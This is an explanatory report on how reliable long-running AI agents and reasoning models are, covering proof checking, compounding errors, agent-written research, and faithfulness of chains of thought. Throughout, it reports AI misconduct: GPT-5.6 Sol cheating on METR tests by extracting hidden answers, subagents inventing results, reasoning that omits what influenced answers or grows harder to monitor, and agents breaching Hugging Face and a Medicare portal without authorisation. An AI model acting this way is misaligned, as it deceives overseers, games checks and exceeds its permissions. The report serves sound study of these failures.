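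### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker verifies that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, but a person still has to judge whether that statement is the intended one, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) explains. Suppose someone wants to prove that every odd prime greater than 2 has a certain property but types "even" instead of "odd". No even prime is greater than 2, so the typed statement is true whatever the property is. The proof checker Lean would accept a proof of it, although that proof establishes nothing about odd primes.

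The program that checked ONCOCIN's rules had a similar limit, since it could find gaps and contradictions but not a dangerous dose. Checking a theorem's statement is still much less work than checking its proof if the statement and its definitions are short.

Proof checkers can also mark benchmarks without an answer key. Lean has a public leaderboard where a program verifies submitted proofs. Its organisers still review each new problem before adding it, because automatic marking would not reveal that a problem was badly stated.

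People who want to rely on the written argument as well as the theorem face another difficulty, because an AI may correct a mistake in the argument while translating it into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrated this with a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The faulty proof relied on the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. Astra used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof, so a user who saw only that Lean had accepted it could have concluded that the faulty argument was correct.

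Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. In one passage, the written paper claims that information about four additional derivatives of a function is enough to control a certain quantity, but the Lean result requires five, which makes it weaker. When they asked Astra to compare the two versions, it found the difference in less than four minutes, and they confirmed it in the code. A model can help find such mismatches, but Bastounis and colleagues argue that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of written mathematics in every case.

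They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The theorem can therefore be correct even if the paper contains a mistake. But a mathematician who wants to use one of the paper's intermediate results elsewhere has to check whether Lean verified that result or a different one.

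## Agents that act over many steps, 2024 to 2026

From 2024, developers released language models that write out their working before they answer, and connected models to tools so that a model could carry out a whole project instead of answering a single question. Most long projects have no equivalent of a proof checker, which can verify every step of a long argument.

A reasoning model is a language model with an extra stage of training. In this stage, the model attempts problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics and coding, and writes out its working, which researchers call a chain of thought. Training then makes the text of successful attempts more likely. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, explain that the rewards for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, depended mainly on the final answer and not on the steps. The model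 still learned to express doubt, go back after a mistake and try another strategy.

An agent is a language model that takes a sequence of actions with tools. It works in a loop:

1. The model reads its instructions and writes a command, for example to run a program or open a web page.
2. An ordinary program, called a scaffold, carries out the command.
3. The scaffold adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again.

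The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished or reaches a limit on time or money. Because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, the scaffold periodically replaces older material with a summary, which may leave out an instruction. Many agents also give parts of the job to subagents, which are further copies of a model.

Unlike a chatbot's user, who can read the whole answer, an agent's user usually sees only the finished product and a short report, not the hundreds of actions behind them. Some of those actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. An agent can carry a wrong result into later work, report something as done when it isn't, satisfy the program that scores it without doing the task, or exceed its permissions.

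### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*^*n*. At 99% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to a chosen level *s*:

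number of steps = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

For an even chance of success, *s* is 0.5.

| Right per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps until the chance falls below half |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 139 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% would barely change its score on a test of single steps, but it would let the agent complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

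The formula assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs them. Real agents violate all three assumptions. If an agent with 99% accuracy finds and repairs 80% of its mistakes, only 0.2% of its steps leave an error behind, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises to 82%. Clustering of errors also raises the completion rate. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions in one run out of ten and then gets a tenth of its steps wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other nine. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes 90% of its tasks.

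### When one mistake leads to another

Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

When Qwen3-32B did not write out its working, it was almost perfect on the first turn, but more than half of its runs contained a mistake within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

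To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100, even though it only had to add the next number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Larger models had the same weakness. Language models learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so earlier mistakes make further mistakes more likely.

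The accuracy of the reasoning versions of Qwen3 on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their working did not refer back to those answers. Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. Without it, even very large models could not reliably add more than about six numbers at once, but Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could add 2,176 with reasoning and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432, each with at least 80% accuracy. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in every 9,750 steps.

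Newer models have replaced all of these. Adding numbers from a list is also far simpler than most jobs, and Sinha and colleagues say success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

### Two research papers by agents

A much harder test came in the summer of 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

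The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The lower-scoring paper is a clear example of an agent building on a wrong intermediate result. The agent was investigating how to detect when a model that predicts entries in tables receives data unlike its training data. It tried six approaches, mostly with small or artificial datasets, and abandoned them all within the first 14 hours of a planned 120-hour run. It then concluded that no signal inside the model could detect such data, and spent the remaining days on a paper defending that claim. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called the inference "a huge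 leap", because a few failed attempts do not show that every attempt must fail.

The mistake would have been hard to find by checking the calculations. The agent supplied code to reproduce every result in the paper and corrected at least one error along the way. When a later experiment seemed to reverse its conclusion, it checked the statistics and found a fault in them. But it never rechecked the inference that the rest of its work depended on.

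One of the agent's own AI reviews had included the right criticism, that six failed statistics did not establish the general claim. But the reviews listed serious and trivial faults side by side, and both agents responded mainly by adding caveats. The automatic reviewer built into the set-up never recommended acceptance, but Kirgis and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove it could recognise good research, since it reviewed only bad papers.

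In the same study, subagents invented or misrepresented results in five cases. The agent coordinating the work caught all five, so none reached the final papers. The researchers had told it to double-check its subagents, and without that instruction the false results might have gone unnoticed. The main agents' final reports were more honest. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again, but its reports to the researchers stated that the reviews were still negative.

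Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They reran the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in OpenAI's own scaffold. The model used up the $3,000 in just over two days and again produced too little evidence and no new contribution.

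The original authors were confident in their verdicts, but they had spent months on the same questions. A manager who had asked for the research because nobody in the company knew the subject would have been much less able to judge it. The writing also made the work harder to judge. David Africa, who co-wrote the other original paper, found the agent's version so heavily hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done.

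### Passing the test without doing the task

The researchers found no sign in the records that either agent in the main experiments cheated. Agents have cheated a good deal in other tests, in one case so much that the testers could not settle on a score.

The non-profit research group METR (2026) measures a model's "time horizon". A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this does not measure how long the model can run. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

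METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In June 2026, it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A program that compared only the final answer with the expected one would have recorded a success.

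The way testers count such attempts can change the result completely. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solving three properly, cheating on four and failing three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the testers discard those attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimates were:

| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
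|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating attempts left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. By comparison, METR had estimated the horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

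Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 by the strictest count, according to Transformer, and beyond what the test could measure by the most generous. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of competing models, based on other benchmarks and the general trend. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

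One explanation for the cheating is that training rewards models for passing a program's checks, even when they pass by a trick. In an earlier report, METR (2025) argues that ignorance is not the cause, because models cheated even though they could recognise that users would not want such behaviour.

METR notes that the wording of the task and the scaffold's instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. When Kirgis and colleagues gave Sol an open research question, it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one. That was a single run, but it suggests that a model's rate of cheating on coding tests with hidden answers does not predict how it will behave on other work.

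### Erratic errors and consistent errors

A model that cheats whenever it can makes a consistent error. Other errors vary from one attempt to the next, so repeating the task can expose them. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked which kind becomes more common as models reason for longer.

They divided errors into bias and variance, as statisticians did for small models, but measured them over repeated attempts by one finished model. Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A, and in ten attempts a model answers A four times and B, C and D twice each. Using squared errors, the calculation is:

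bias² = (1 − 0.4)² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48

variance = 0.4 × 0.6 + 3 × (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.72

Variance makes up 0.72 of a total of 1.20, or 60%. Hägele and colleagues call this share error-incoherence. It would be zero for a model that answers B all ten times.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science questions, software tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance.

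Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Even then, the longer attempts were more erratic, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. This is good evidence that length itself is associated with erratic errors, but it doesn't show that length causes them. A model may instead write more because it has become confused.

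Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less erratic on easy questions but tended to be more erratic on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. As with mistranslations, a larger share of erratic errors does not necessarily mean more of them, because the total number of errors may have fallen.

Averaging several attempts divided the variance by the number of attempts, so two attempts halved it. This is useful for exam questions, but Hägele and colleagues point out that it is often impractical for an agent, because nobody can restore the world to its earlier state and run the job again.

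These tests had clear right answers, and the researchers believed the models had been trained to do what the tests required. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve. Their results therefore do not contradict METR's. A model can be erratic on hard questions and still repeatedly exploit a badly designed scorer.

### What written reasoning leaves out

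If an agent's final figure is wrong, a reviewer can search its chain of thought for the line where the mistake first appears. Earlier neural networks provided no such record. The chain of thought may also mention a plan to look up the scorer's hidden answers, which the finished product would not reveal.

A chain of thought, unlike MYCIN's record of the rules it had applied, is more text from the same model, and it can omit whatever produced the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the real causes of the answer.

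Chua and Evans tested this by adding a cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. They kept only the cases where the model changed its answer to match the cue, and had another model judge whether the written reasoning acknowledged the cue's influence. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the professor's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is based on the same underlying model but lacks the reasoning training.

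How often models acknowledged a cue depended heavily on the cue. When a black square marked the suggested answer, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged it only 25% of the time. When a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", almost no model acknowledged that the question had changed its answer. Chua and Evans concluded that reasoning models were more faithful than older ones but still unreliable.

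In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on twelve open-weight reasoning models. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training type predicted them better than model size did. Based on a keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did, so a user who sees only the answer would miss most of these influences. The exact rates are uncertain because when Young had earlier applied three classification methods to the same cases, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

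Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same problem without planting artificial cues, using 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, it reasoned correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and answered no. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often answered no again, this time arguing that such a comparison is meaningless for places on different continents. Each argument looks plausible alone, so only someone who saw both would suspect that the model tended to answer "no" and generated reasons to fit.

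Such pairs made up 13.5% of all pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. These percentages are much lower than the omission rates in the cue experiments, partly because they are shares of all question pairs, including those in which researchers didn't know whether anything had swayed the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that such pairs could also arise because different wordings lead a model to recall different facts.

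A model's written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* compares it to a scratchpad that a model uses for work it cannot do otherwise. In METR's experiments, when a model had to write out its reasoning to use a clue, an automatic monitor could almost always detect the clue from what it wrote. A model can follow a professor's opinion without writing anything down, but it cannot easily carry out a complicated plan that way, so written reasoning should reveal elaborate misconduct more reliably than a simple bias.

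This advantage may not last. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. METR had been reassured by how fairly open Sol's misconduct was, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misconduct. METR added that a sharp fall in visible misconduct in later models could mean that training had taught them to avoid detection.

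### How long it took to notice

Agents can also do things that nobody has authorised, and this can go unnoticed for days. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI established on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible.

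The other delay was longer, at least six weeks. OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, on 18 June, but the company did not know about it until August.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | Delay from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Medicare portal access | 18 June | August | 44 to 74 days |

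In the Hugging Face case, the victim knew about the attack before OpenAI knew who had carried it out. Outsiders may therefore be best placed to notice an agent's error even though they have no access to its records, and the people who have the records may not know there is anything to look for.

Two incidents are too few to establish a typical delay, and an average of known cases will tend to be too short because it leaves out incidents nobody has discovered yet.

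Once investigators know where to look, agents can be easier to investigate than people. A scaffold can save every command, every result and the written reasoning between them, and few investigations of human groups have such a complete record. With such records, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) could report that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

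Kirgis and colleagues used their agents' logs in the same way. They could tell to within hours when each agent had given up an idea, how much of its budget it had spent by then and which instructions it later ignored. The logs, unlike the finished paper, also showed that one agent had saved an access token, which works like a password, among the project's files.

Reading such logs takes time, and the researchers had only a handful of runs to examine. They warn that they may have noticed the failures they expected more readily than others, and they released most of the material so that other people could check their interpretation.
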